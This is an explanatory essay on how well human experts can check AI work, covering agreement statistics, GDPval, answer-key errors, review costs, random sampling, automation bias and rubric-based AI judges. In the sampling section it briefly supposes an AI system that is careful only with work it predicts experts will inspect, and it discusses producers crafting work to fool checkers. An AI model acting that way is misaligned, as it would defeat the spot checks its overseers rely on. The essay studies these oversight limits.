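Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others without noticing which are which. The blood-pressure trial discussed earlier shows how this happens within one document.

A statistician who reviews the AI system's trial plan can judge well whether the proposed test suits the data. If she is unsure, she can simulate thousands of trials of a drug that has no effect and count how often the test gives a false positive. This takes minutes, and the rate should be about 5%. Her estimate of how many patients will drop out is also useful, because every trial she has worked on has shown her the actual number within a year or two.

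Her own experience helps her less in judging the endpoint. She may see a few dozen trials in a career, too few to learn how well twelve-week blood pressure predicts strokes. She can rely on her field's long records of both, but a new blood marker would have no such records, so her judgement of it would be closer to a guess. She is in much the same position as Tetlock's forecasters when she predicts whether the drug will beat the placebo, and she has had no feedback on the twenty-year safety prediction.

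If the company asks her to score the plan out of 10, her score will combine all of these. She may feel equally sure of every part. If she judged each part separately, the company could rely on her verdicts where she has had the chance to learn, and look for other evidence on the rest.

### Measuring agreement

Psychologists could check the predictions of Tetlock's forecasters against events. Nobody can quickly check a legal memo or a marketing plan that way, so evaluators usually compare experts' verdicts with one another.

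The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two experts give the same verdict. It can look impressive for a bad reason. Suppose two statisticians each review 100 plans for serious flaws, and each passes 90. If both had chosen at random, they would still both pass about 81 plans and both fail about 1, so they would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

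If the two statisticians agree on 90 plans, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

Experts can agree closely and all be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether, so a high kappa does not show that their verdicts are correct. Disagreement is more informative when a question has one right answer, because two experts who give opposite verdicts cannot both be right. If they agree on a share A of such yes-or-no questions, their average accuracy is at most (1 + A) / 2, and it can be as low as (1 − A) / 2 if they are wrong every time they agree.

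### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to grade AI on professional work by expert verdict. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each sector, the highest-earning occupations that people do mainly on a computer. That gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and estate agents. Professionals from those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished product that a professional delivered. An average task takes a professional about seven hours.

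The professionals had at least four years' experience, with an average of 14, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI based its main results on 220 of the tasks, which it published as the "gold subset".

To grade a model's work, an expert in the occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranked the products. The average comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human's product, for nine comparisons per task.

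The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but left the style alone. They admit that graders may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have let these clues affect their verdict.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Judging by the experts' written reasons, Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, and Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver files they had promised. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. Claude did best on the look of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as correct calculations.

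Presentation clearly affected the verdicts, though it is hard to tell how much. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons for plain text and 48% for slide decks. But the text and slide tasks came from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause. In another test, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, above all by converting its pages to images and looking at them. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, and the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs were gone. A client would object to black squares too, so this was partly a real improvement. The worry is that every grader could miss a wrong figure in a handsome document.

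The 2025 scores are now out of date. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave the share of wins and ties as 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More recent announcements have reported how models compare with each other, which does not show how any of them compares with a human professional. In July OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed results from GDPval-AA, a variant that rates models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess, with GPT-5.6 Sol at about 1,748 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 1,760. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on an internal successor, GDPval v2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

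### What 71% agreement implies

Patwardhan and colleagues also found that two experts who judged the same product agreed 70.8% of the time. They scored a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. If 71% were a plain match rate on a two-way choice, where chance alone gives 50%, kappa would be about 0.42. The researchers avoided kappa because it is less suited to ordered scores with ties.

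How often is each expert right? Assume that one of the two products really is better, that both experts have the same accuracy p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A majority of three such experts is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%, and a majority of five about 96%. On these assumptions, a modest agreement rate is no obstacle to a good standard, as long as the evaluator pays for enough verdicts.

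The equation has a second solution, p ≈ 0.18, because experts who are wrong 82% of the time agree with each other as often as experts who are right 82% of the time. Nobody believes the GDPval graders are wrong that often, but the agreement rate cannot rule it out, so rejecting it depends on background knowledge about the graders and their tasks.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose that on some share of the tasks every expert makes the same mistake, perhaps because the worse product looks better, and that on the rest their errors are independent. The experts always agree on the first group, so they must agree less often on the others to keep the total at 71%. The same calculation then gives very different accuracies:

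| Tasks on which all experts share a mistake | One expert is right | Majority of three is right | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| 10% | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 61% | 69% | 80% |

All three rows fit the GDPval figure equally well, but voting can remove only the independent errors. Planting errors in the work for experts to find, or comparing their verdicts with later outcomes, would show which row applies.

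Agreement also depends on what the experts are comparing. Patwardhan and colleagues found it highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. When two products are nearly equal in quality, even competent experts will split, and a wrong choice does little harm. The researchers asked other experts to re-examine the tasks GPT-5 had lost. These experts thought GPT-5's work was better in 23% of ratings and acceptable but weaker in nearly half. They rated it bad in about a quarter and catastrophic in about 3%. For a company deciding whether to use the work, the catastrophic failures matter far more than the close calls, but a win rate does not distinguish between them.

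The 71% therefore depends as much on the models of 2025 as on the graders. The tasks also made agreement easier, since the graders considered 89% of them well specified. Vague requests leave experts more room to differ about what the client wanted.

### Psychiatrists who disagreed on principle

The calculation above assumes that one product really is better. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where that assumption looks doubtful. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, and collected 360 replies from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm, without knowing which model had written it. The psychiatrists had detailed written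 descriptions of each score and had practised together for 90 minutes.

For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, rather than from differences between scorers or random error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Their scores differed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide, and least on replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

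An intraclass correlation (ICC) can be low simply because the items scored are similar. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 21 AI-written plans for a cancer study, and their ICC was −0.15. Their ratings differed by an average of only 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, but the plans varied little in quality. The researchers were looking for an effect of 0.39 points, which is smaller than the average gap between the two experts, so a study like this needs more raters or more plans.

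More raters would not have settled the psychiatrists' differences, because the differences followed a pattern. On one of the eight qualities, whether the reply made the limits of an AI system clear, the third psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where the first gave a 4. In an interview, the third psychiatrist explained that a high score required the reply to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The interviews suggested that the psychiatrists' priorities also differed more broadly. The first cared most about whether a reply could hurt someone, the second about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third about whether it would suit people from different cultures.

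When experts disagree, researchers often use adjudication, in which the experts discuss the case until they agree. Jafari and colleagues argue that it would fail here. The practice session had already dealt with misunderstandings of the task, and a longer one might only have produced conformity. The psychiatrists understood the scale but differed over what a good reply is, so to agree, one of them would have had to give up a defensible view of the job. Adjudication also assumes that there is a right answer to find, and one of the psychiatrists remarked that there is "no blood test for a good response". Averaging the scores is no better, because a 4 and a 2 average to a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right. A reward model trained on such averages would learn a standard that none of the psychiatrists chose.

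The argument is persuasive for the question about an AI's limits, but less so for the rest. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored a reply differently a second time. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every quality, but treats the third psychiatrist's high harm scores as a sign that this psychiatrist saw more danger. If 5 meant the least harm, that psychiatrist's outlook was less coherent than the paper suggests.

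Better questions might also have removed some of the disagreement. All three would give the same answer to "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?" The remaining question is whether it should say so, which is partly factual, because a trial could test whether a reminder drives isolated people away. But no trial could settle how to weigh a few people who stop asking for help against others who trust a chatbot too much.

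Some of the psychiatrists' uncertainty was about facts nobody could supply. Whether a reply helps depends on what the person does over the following months, and the psychiatrists never saw that person. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, even with patients they had met. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, intuition is unlikely to be reliable here.

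### Wrong answers in the key

Experts probably do better when they write questions in their own field that have a definite answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark published in 2025, contains 2,500 such questions, which specialists around the world wrote to be too hard for the AI models of the time.

*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) reports an audit by the non-profit research lab FutureHouse. An AI agent searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and human experts then checked a sample of the results. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicts 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which last about a millisecond, and theorists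 expect the element to be a solid that reacts with other elements. The exam's organisers later had experts review the biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that about 18% of the answers were disputed.

Either figure is high for questions that specialists wrote and other specialists reviewed. One reason is that reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. Another is that the organisers accepted only questions that leading AI models got wrong. This favoured questions with mistaken official answers, because a model will nearly always be marked wrong on them.

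This effect can be large. Suppose that specialists submit 100 questions, 5 of which have wrong answers, and that the models solve 80% of the 95 sound ones. The models fail all 5 faulty questions and 19 sound ones. If the exam keeps only the questions the models fail, it has 24 questions, and about 21% of its answers are wrong, compared with 5% of those submitted.

When experts review only the cases in which a model disagrees with them, more of those cases will be the expert's mistake as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, with access to tools, GPT-6 Astra scores 57% on Humanity's Last Exam and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65%. If about 18% of the answers in the exam's key are wrong, a large part of these models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the key. A flawless system would then score about 82%, and a higher score would mean that a model had reproduced some of the experts'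 mistakes.

### Peer review, run twice

NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, has twice measured how often its experts agree. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions, 166 papers, to two separate committees. The committees reached opposite accept-or-reject decisions on 26% of them.

The two committees agreed on 74% of papers, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most submissions are rejected. With an acceptance rate of about 22.5%, two committees that chose at random would agree on 0.225² + 0.775², or 65%, of papers, so kappa is only about 0.26. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected more than half.

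The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and the organisers estimated that rerunning the review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Reviewing had not become noticeably more consistent in seven years, during which the conference had grown greatly.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often the papers had been cited. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no relation to later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result fits what experts do with other fuzzy tasks, such as the choice of endpoint. Peer review is more useful for keeping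 bad AI research out of use than for ranking good research.

### Telling the kinds of disagreement apart

When experts disagree about a piece of AI work, the right response depends on why they disagree. The agreement rate alone doesn't show the reason, but a few further checks can.

The cheapest way to check an expert's consistency is to give them some of the same work again a few weeks later, without telling them. If a statistician passes a trial plan in March and fails the same plan in April, the difference is noise. Collecting more verdicts, or using a checklist that makes her look at the same things each time, will reduce it. Much of the disagreement between NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers may be noise of this kind, though reviewers' differing tastes in research must account for some of it.

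If each expert is consistent but they still disagree, the next step is to examine their reasons. Suppose one statistician rejects the plan because she thinks twelve-week blood pressure is a poor predictor of strokes for this type of drug, and her colleague disagrees. One of them is wrong about a fact, and the records of earlier trials may show which, so checking those records is better than taking a majority vote.

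Suppose instead that both experts accept the same records, but one would rather get a useful drug to patients two years sooner and the other would rather be surer that it prevents strokes. They have a legitimate difference of values, not a statistical disagreement, as the psychiatrists did over reminders that a chatbot is not a professional. Whoever has the authority to make the trade-off, such as a regulator, should decide, ideally after hearing from patients. An evaluator who averages the two verdicts also makes a value judgement, without disclosing it.

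A task is not expert-assessable, however, if it involves a factual dispute that the experts have no means of settling. For example, two pharmacologists may disagree about the twenty-year safety prediction, and neither may be able to name any evidence obtainable within a reasonable time that would change the other's mind. A task is also not expert-assessable if reviewers regularly miss flaws planted in the work. Agreement among the experts would not be reassuring in either case. Pharmacologists who agree that the prediction is plausible have had as little feedback on twenty-year predictions as those who disagree about it.

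## How much work experts can check

Even reliable experts have limited time. If checking a piece of AI work takes almost as long as doing it, handing the work to an AI system saves little time, however good the system is. The amount of work experts can supervise therefore depends on how much easier it is to check work than to do it.

### Is judging easier than producing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike begins the case that evaluation is easier than generation with an example from computer science. Computers can quickly check solutions to problems in the class NP, but most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve. Wei uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A puzzle can take an hour to solve and a minute to check.

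Leike also argues that companies cannot spend as long evaluating their employees as the employees spend working, yet promotions and dismissals are not random. A NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, by Leike's estimate, but about 12 to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Leike points out that the committees in the 2021 experiment still agreed on most papers, though chance may account for much of that agreement. In three hours, a reviewer can form an opinion of a paper but cannot rerun its experiments.

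John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the principle is false in general. NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument from computer science applies only to problems where checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever. It is trivial to write one that finishes, such as a program that prints a single word and stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it finishes.

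One reply is that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible program. Someone who orders a program that finishes running can reject any that doesn't obviously do so and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall can send back one that needs a precision instrument to measure. Wentworth answers that this stops working when the producer is looking for work that will fool the customer. A security reviewer, for example, has to rule out a hole anywhere in the software, because an attacker needs to hide only one.

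People on Leike's side respond that a hole, like the programmer's bug, is easy to confirm once somebody points it out. But confirming one hole does not show that there are no others, and a reviewer who hears of no holes may have a poor critic.

Leike's principle holds when the checker wants to know whether the work has some visible property. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wentworth's objection applies when the checker wants to know that nothing is wrong anywhere, for example that no unusual input will make the site reveal private messages. Leike concedes that if people dare not run a piece of code because it might be malicious, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

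The producer can also make work easier to check by supplying evidence. For example, it is very hard to establish that a number is the product of exactly two large primes, but the check is easy if the producer supplies the primes. Similarly, a company can require an AI system to submit its data, code and sources with its conclusions.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a wide disagreement with Paul Christiano to whether work is generally easy to check. If it is, people can safely delegate almost anything. A general answer is not much help to a company with a particular kind of work to check, which needs to know how long the check takes.

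### Reviewing and redoing

Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts needed an average of 109 minutes to grade a model's attempt at a professional task from GDPval when they had not seen the task before. Doing the task took a professional an average of 404 minutes, according to the task writers' estimates, which other professionals checked. At median wages, the grading cost $86 and the work $361.

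The researchers then considered a professional who asks a model for the work, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time to do the task by hand, and w is the chance that the model's work passes. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professionals, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and its work passed 39% of the time. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. If the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one passes, the average falls to (4.5 + 109) / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes, or 1.39 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, whose work passed 12.5% of the time, trying the model first made the professional slower.

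When the model's own time is negligible, trying it once saves time only if w is greater than R / H, which is 27% here. Newer models are far above that. If 85% of a model's work passed, close to the share of wins and ties that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5, the expected time would be about 170 minutes, or 2.4 times faster. Even a perfect model would only bring it down to 109 minutes, or 3.7 times faster, as long as an expert reviewed everything.

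Some of the assumptions underrate the models. The formula counts every loss to a human as work that needs redoing, although experts thought nearly half of GPT-5's losing products were usable. It also ignores the time companies spend reviewing human work. Other assumptions overrate the models by treating every review as correct and leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### A thousand deliverables a day

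Suppose a company's AI systems produce 1,000 deliverables of this kind every day, and its experts work eight hours a day.

| | Expert hours a day | Experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts do the work themselves, at 7 hours each | 7,000 | 875 |
| One expert checks each piece, at 1 hour | 1,000 | 125 |
| One expert checks each piece, at 109 minutes | 1,817 | 227 |
| Three experts check each piece, at 109 minutes | 5,450 | 681 |

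An expert can therefore check at most about seven times as much work as they could do in the same time, and less than four times as much at the measured review time. By the earlier calculations, a panel of three is much more accurate than one expert when errors are independent, but having three experts check each piece of work removes most of the remaining gain.

A company can increase its AI output tenfold by buying more computing power, but it would then need ten times as many reviewers to check it. Leike said in Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that if AI systems did the work of millions of researchers, people could not look at all of it and would miss important bugs.

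### Checking a random sample

A company that cannot check everything can check some of the work, chosen at random, and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a share p of the deliverables contain a serious error. The chance that n randomly chosen deliverables are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. If experts check n deliverables and find no errors, the company can ask how large p could be without making that result surprising. Setting the chance at 5% gives

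(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean checks, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The number of deliverables hardly matters. Three hundred checks support the same conclusion about ten thousand deliverables or ten million, which is what makes sampling so much cheaper than full review. At 109 minutes each, they take 545 hours.

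The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, they will find an error in a share 0.6p of the work, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (0.6 × n)

or about 1.7% after 300 clean checks. The company can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, as Leike recommended, though real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. For mistakes that every reviewer shares, the catch rate is zero, and no number of clean checks limits how common they are.

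The sample also has to be random, because an AI system that could tell which pieces the experts would examine could be careful only with those. And it has to come from the system the company is using now. If experts check 300 pieces of work from last month's model and find no errors, that is only weak evidence about its replacement.

### Rare disasters

Sampling works well when mistakes are small and the company can repair them. Suppose a faulty deliverable costs $361 to fix, the price of having a professional redo it. At an error rate of 1.7%, the company would pay about $6,000 a day for repairs, compared with $86,000 to have an expert review all 1,000 daily deliverables. The company would do better to check a sample, fix the errors customers report, and sample again when the model changes.

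Suppose that one deliverable in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs $100 million, such as a wrong dose that reaches thousands of patients. At 1,000 deliverables a day, this would happen about every ten days. A sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing no such mistake, so the company would probably find none and feel reassured. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 checks that find no such mistake, even with reviewers who never missed one. That is about 54,500 hours of work, or roughly 27 years for one full-time expert. Measuring the rate also would not catch the mistakes outside the sample.

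Checking a sample of a model's work can be more useful when the model is weak than when it is good. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval as catastrophic, or roughly 2% of all its deliverables. A few hundred checks would almost certainly reveal a problem that common. As models improve, the remaining catastrophic failures become too rare to appear in a sample small enough for experts to check. Meanwhile, the number of deliverables keeps growing, and the number of catastrophic failures may grow with it.

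A company can have experts check all work in dangerous categories, such as dosing instructions, and a sample of the rest. This requires knowing in advance which categories are dangerous, and even a routine letter can contain a fatal error. The sample is also more useful if an AI model grades the work the experts don't check, a method the next section covers.

### The burden of checking at work

Reviewing is already a large part of some people's jobs. An essay in Social Europe cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers, in which 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone work because a colleague had relied too heavily on AI. In the same poll, 77% of workers said they reviewed AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand. However, a randomised trial by METR showed that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work.

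*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) studied 16 developers as they completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. AI tools were randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, they had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

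The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time, judging by screen recordings of some of the tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI and would still have taken about 8% longer without this work (1.19 × 0.91 ≈ 1.08), so checking explains only part of the slowdown. The developers also spent time writing instructions for the AI and waiting for its answers, and they knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add.

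The 19% figure is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the same records also support the claim that AI increased the developers' hours by 24%. The study had only 16 developers, and a method designed for small samples gives a range that just includes no effect. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

METR (2026) reports a follow-up, begun in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and the new recruits were 4% faster, but the ranges around both estimates again include no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. The early slowdown is therefore a poor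 guide to current tools. Developers in the first trial mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time, which is still a reason to time reviews rather than ask people how long they take.

Reviewers also do extra work just because they can see AI output. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a tool that drafts a fix whenever a reviewer criticises code. Reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at the code because they felt responsible for checking the draft too. Collapsing the drafts in the reviewers' view eliminated the extra time, but left most of the checking to the programmer who wrote the code.

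### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who spends enough time on the work can accept its mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

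The researchers made up the suggestions, included far more errors than a real system would make, and attached no consequences to the readings, so the drop in practice may be much smaller. Physicians in another experiment did about as badly when they thought the same wrong advice came from a human expert. The problem may be how people use advice in general, rather than a special trust in machines.

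A missing warning can mislead people too. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service caught a median of 71% of a set of cancers without AI. When they used an AI system that had missed those cancers, they caught 39%. Training does not reliably prevent this bias. In a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

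Automation bias makes a sample look better than it should. If reviewers who normally catch 60% of errors catch only 30% because they trust the system, they are more likely to report a clean sample, and the upper bound on the error rate after 300 clean checks is 3.3% rather than 1.7%. A company that measured the catch rate only once, when reviewers were fresh and suspicious, would miss the drop. Planting errors regularly would keep the catch-rate estimate current and give reviewers a reason to stay alert.

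People can also work well with AI systems. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. But in a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 did not measurably improve their diagnoses of complex written cases, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did. Sánchez suggests that the results differ because a doctor can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the dispute between Leike and Wentworth, but neither trial tested it.

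### Where the next experts come from

The calculations so far are based on a fixed supply of experts. But people become good judges through long practice with clear feedback, and much of that practice is the work that AI systems now take over. A statistician who has never written a trial plan may be a poor judge of one.

The best-known evidence that AI use can erode skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. In 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced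 doctors, the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers used past records and did not assign examinations at random. As Sánchez notes, a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the drop, and three months is too short to show whether it lasts. The doctors may also have kept their skills but become less attentive.

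A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less established measure than adenomas. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after it. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, but after its removal the rate was not significantly different from the starting rate. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

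The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to help a company that intends to keep using it.

Neither study covers people who never learned the task. In both, the doctors still performed the whole examination and the AI only pointed things out, whereas an AI system that writes the entire trial plan takes away much more of the practice. School students in Turkey are a closer comparison, though they were learning mathematics, not a profession. According to Social Europe, those who practised with an AI tutor that gave answers did worse in the exam than students who had never used it, while a version that gave only hints did no harm.

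Aviation has faced a similar problem, and in 2013 US regulators urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because automation had eroded their skills. The company with 1,000 deliverables a day could likewise have its experts work unaided for a fifth of their hours, with beginners working unaided for much longer. It would then need about 284 experts to check everything, instead of 227, not counting anyone in training.

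## Copying expert judgement into rubrics and AI judges

A company that cannot employ hundreds of expert reviewers can try to copy expert judgement instead. It writes its experts' standards into a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work, and has an AI judge apply the rubric to everything its systems produce. The judge is cheap and fast, but its verdicts are useful only if they are close to those the experts would have given.

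### From interviews to an AI judge

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a judge, using AI answers to questions about news and politics as the test case. All five authors belong to Forum AI, a company that builds these systems, so they had an interest in a good result.

Forum AI began by spending several hundred hours interviewing senior practitioners in several fields, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. The interviewers showed them AI-written answers and asked what they noticed and what would have changed their verdict, rather than asking only for general principles. The technique draws on Gary Klein's research into how experts make decisions.

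A small group then turns the transcripts into written criteria. To judge the sources an answer cites, for example, a reviewer labels each one as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal, and notes whether a government controls the outlet. The Russian broadcaster RT counts as state-controlled, but the BBC does not, because it is editorially independent. A formula converts the labels into a score from 0 to 100. Neutrality needed a flowchart, because what counts as neutral depends on the question. If a user asks for the case for one side, an answer that makes that case is neutral and a refusal is not.

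Next, a different group of experts applies the criteria to a set of AI answers. Two experts label each answer independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If the experts keep disagreeing about a criterion, the team rewrites it. When they differ on principle, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The final label then hides a legitimate difference of opinion, a drawback Jafari and colleagues saw when adjudicating between their psychiatrists. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to record such disagreements in future.

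Engineers build the judge only after this. They compare its labels with the experts', find the criteria on which the two differ most, adjust the judge and repeat. The criteria stay fixed throughout. An AI model makes the decisions that need judgement, and ordinary code does the rest, such as adding up scores. The engineers run the final test on answers not used in the tuning, because a judge can match a few hundred familiar examples without having captured the experts' standard.

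As the last step, experts should regularly grade a fresh random sample of the work the judge has graded, because new topics and new AI models will eventually produce answers unlike any the experts labelled. Goldfarb and colleagues replace about a third of their test questions as the news changes, but they describe no expert checks once the judge is in use.

### How close the copy is

Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. They measured the judge with F1, which combines precision and recall. For a given label, precision is how often the experts agreed when the judge applied it, and recall is how often the judge applied it when the experts did.

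F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Two experts (alpha) | AI judge against the experts' final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns are not comparable because F1 does not correct for chance, so the judge's higher scores on three of the four rows do not show that it does better than the experts. If one source in ten were state-controlled, a judge that never applied that label would still have an average F1 of about 0.85, weighted by group size.

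The published figures allow a fairer comparison for neutrality. The judge matched the final label on 86% of 159 answers. An alpha of 0.72 implies that the two experts agreed with each other on about 87%. If the senior expert sided with one of them whenever they differed, the experts matched the final label about 93% of the time on average, so the judge's verdict differed from it about twice as often as an expert's did. This comparison favours the experts, because their own verdicts went into the final label, but it doesn't support the claim that the judge was as good as they were.

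The judge did much better than AI agents that had to invent their own criteria. It agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for a rubric written by OpenAI's Codex and 0.03 for one written by Anthropic's Claude Code. But these agents had never seen an expert's label, and the experts had defined what counted as a bad source, so the test mainly shows that a capable model cannot guess a particular panel's standard. Even the tuned judge's ranking of whole answers by source quality had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ranking.

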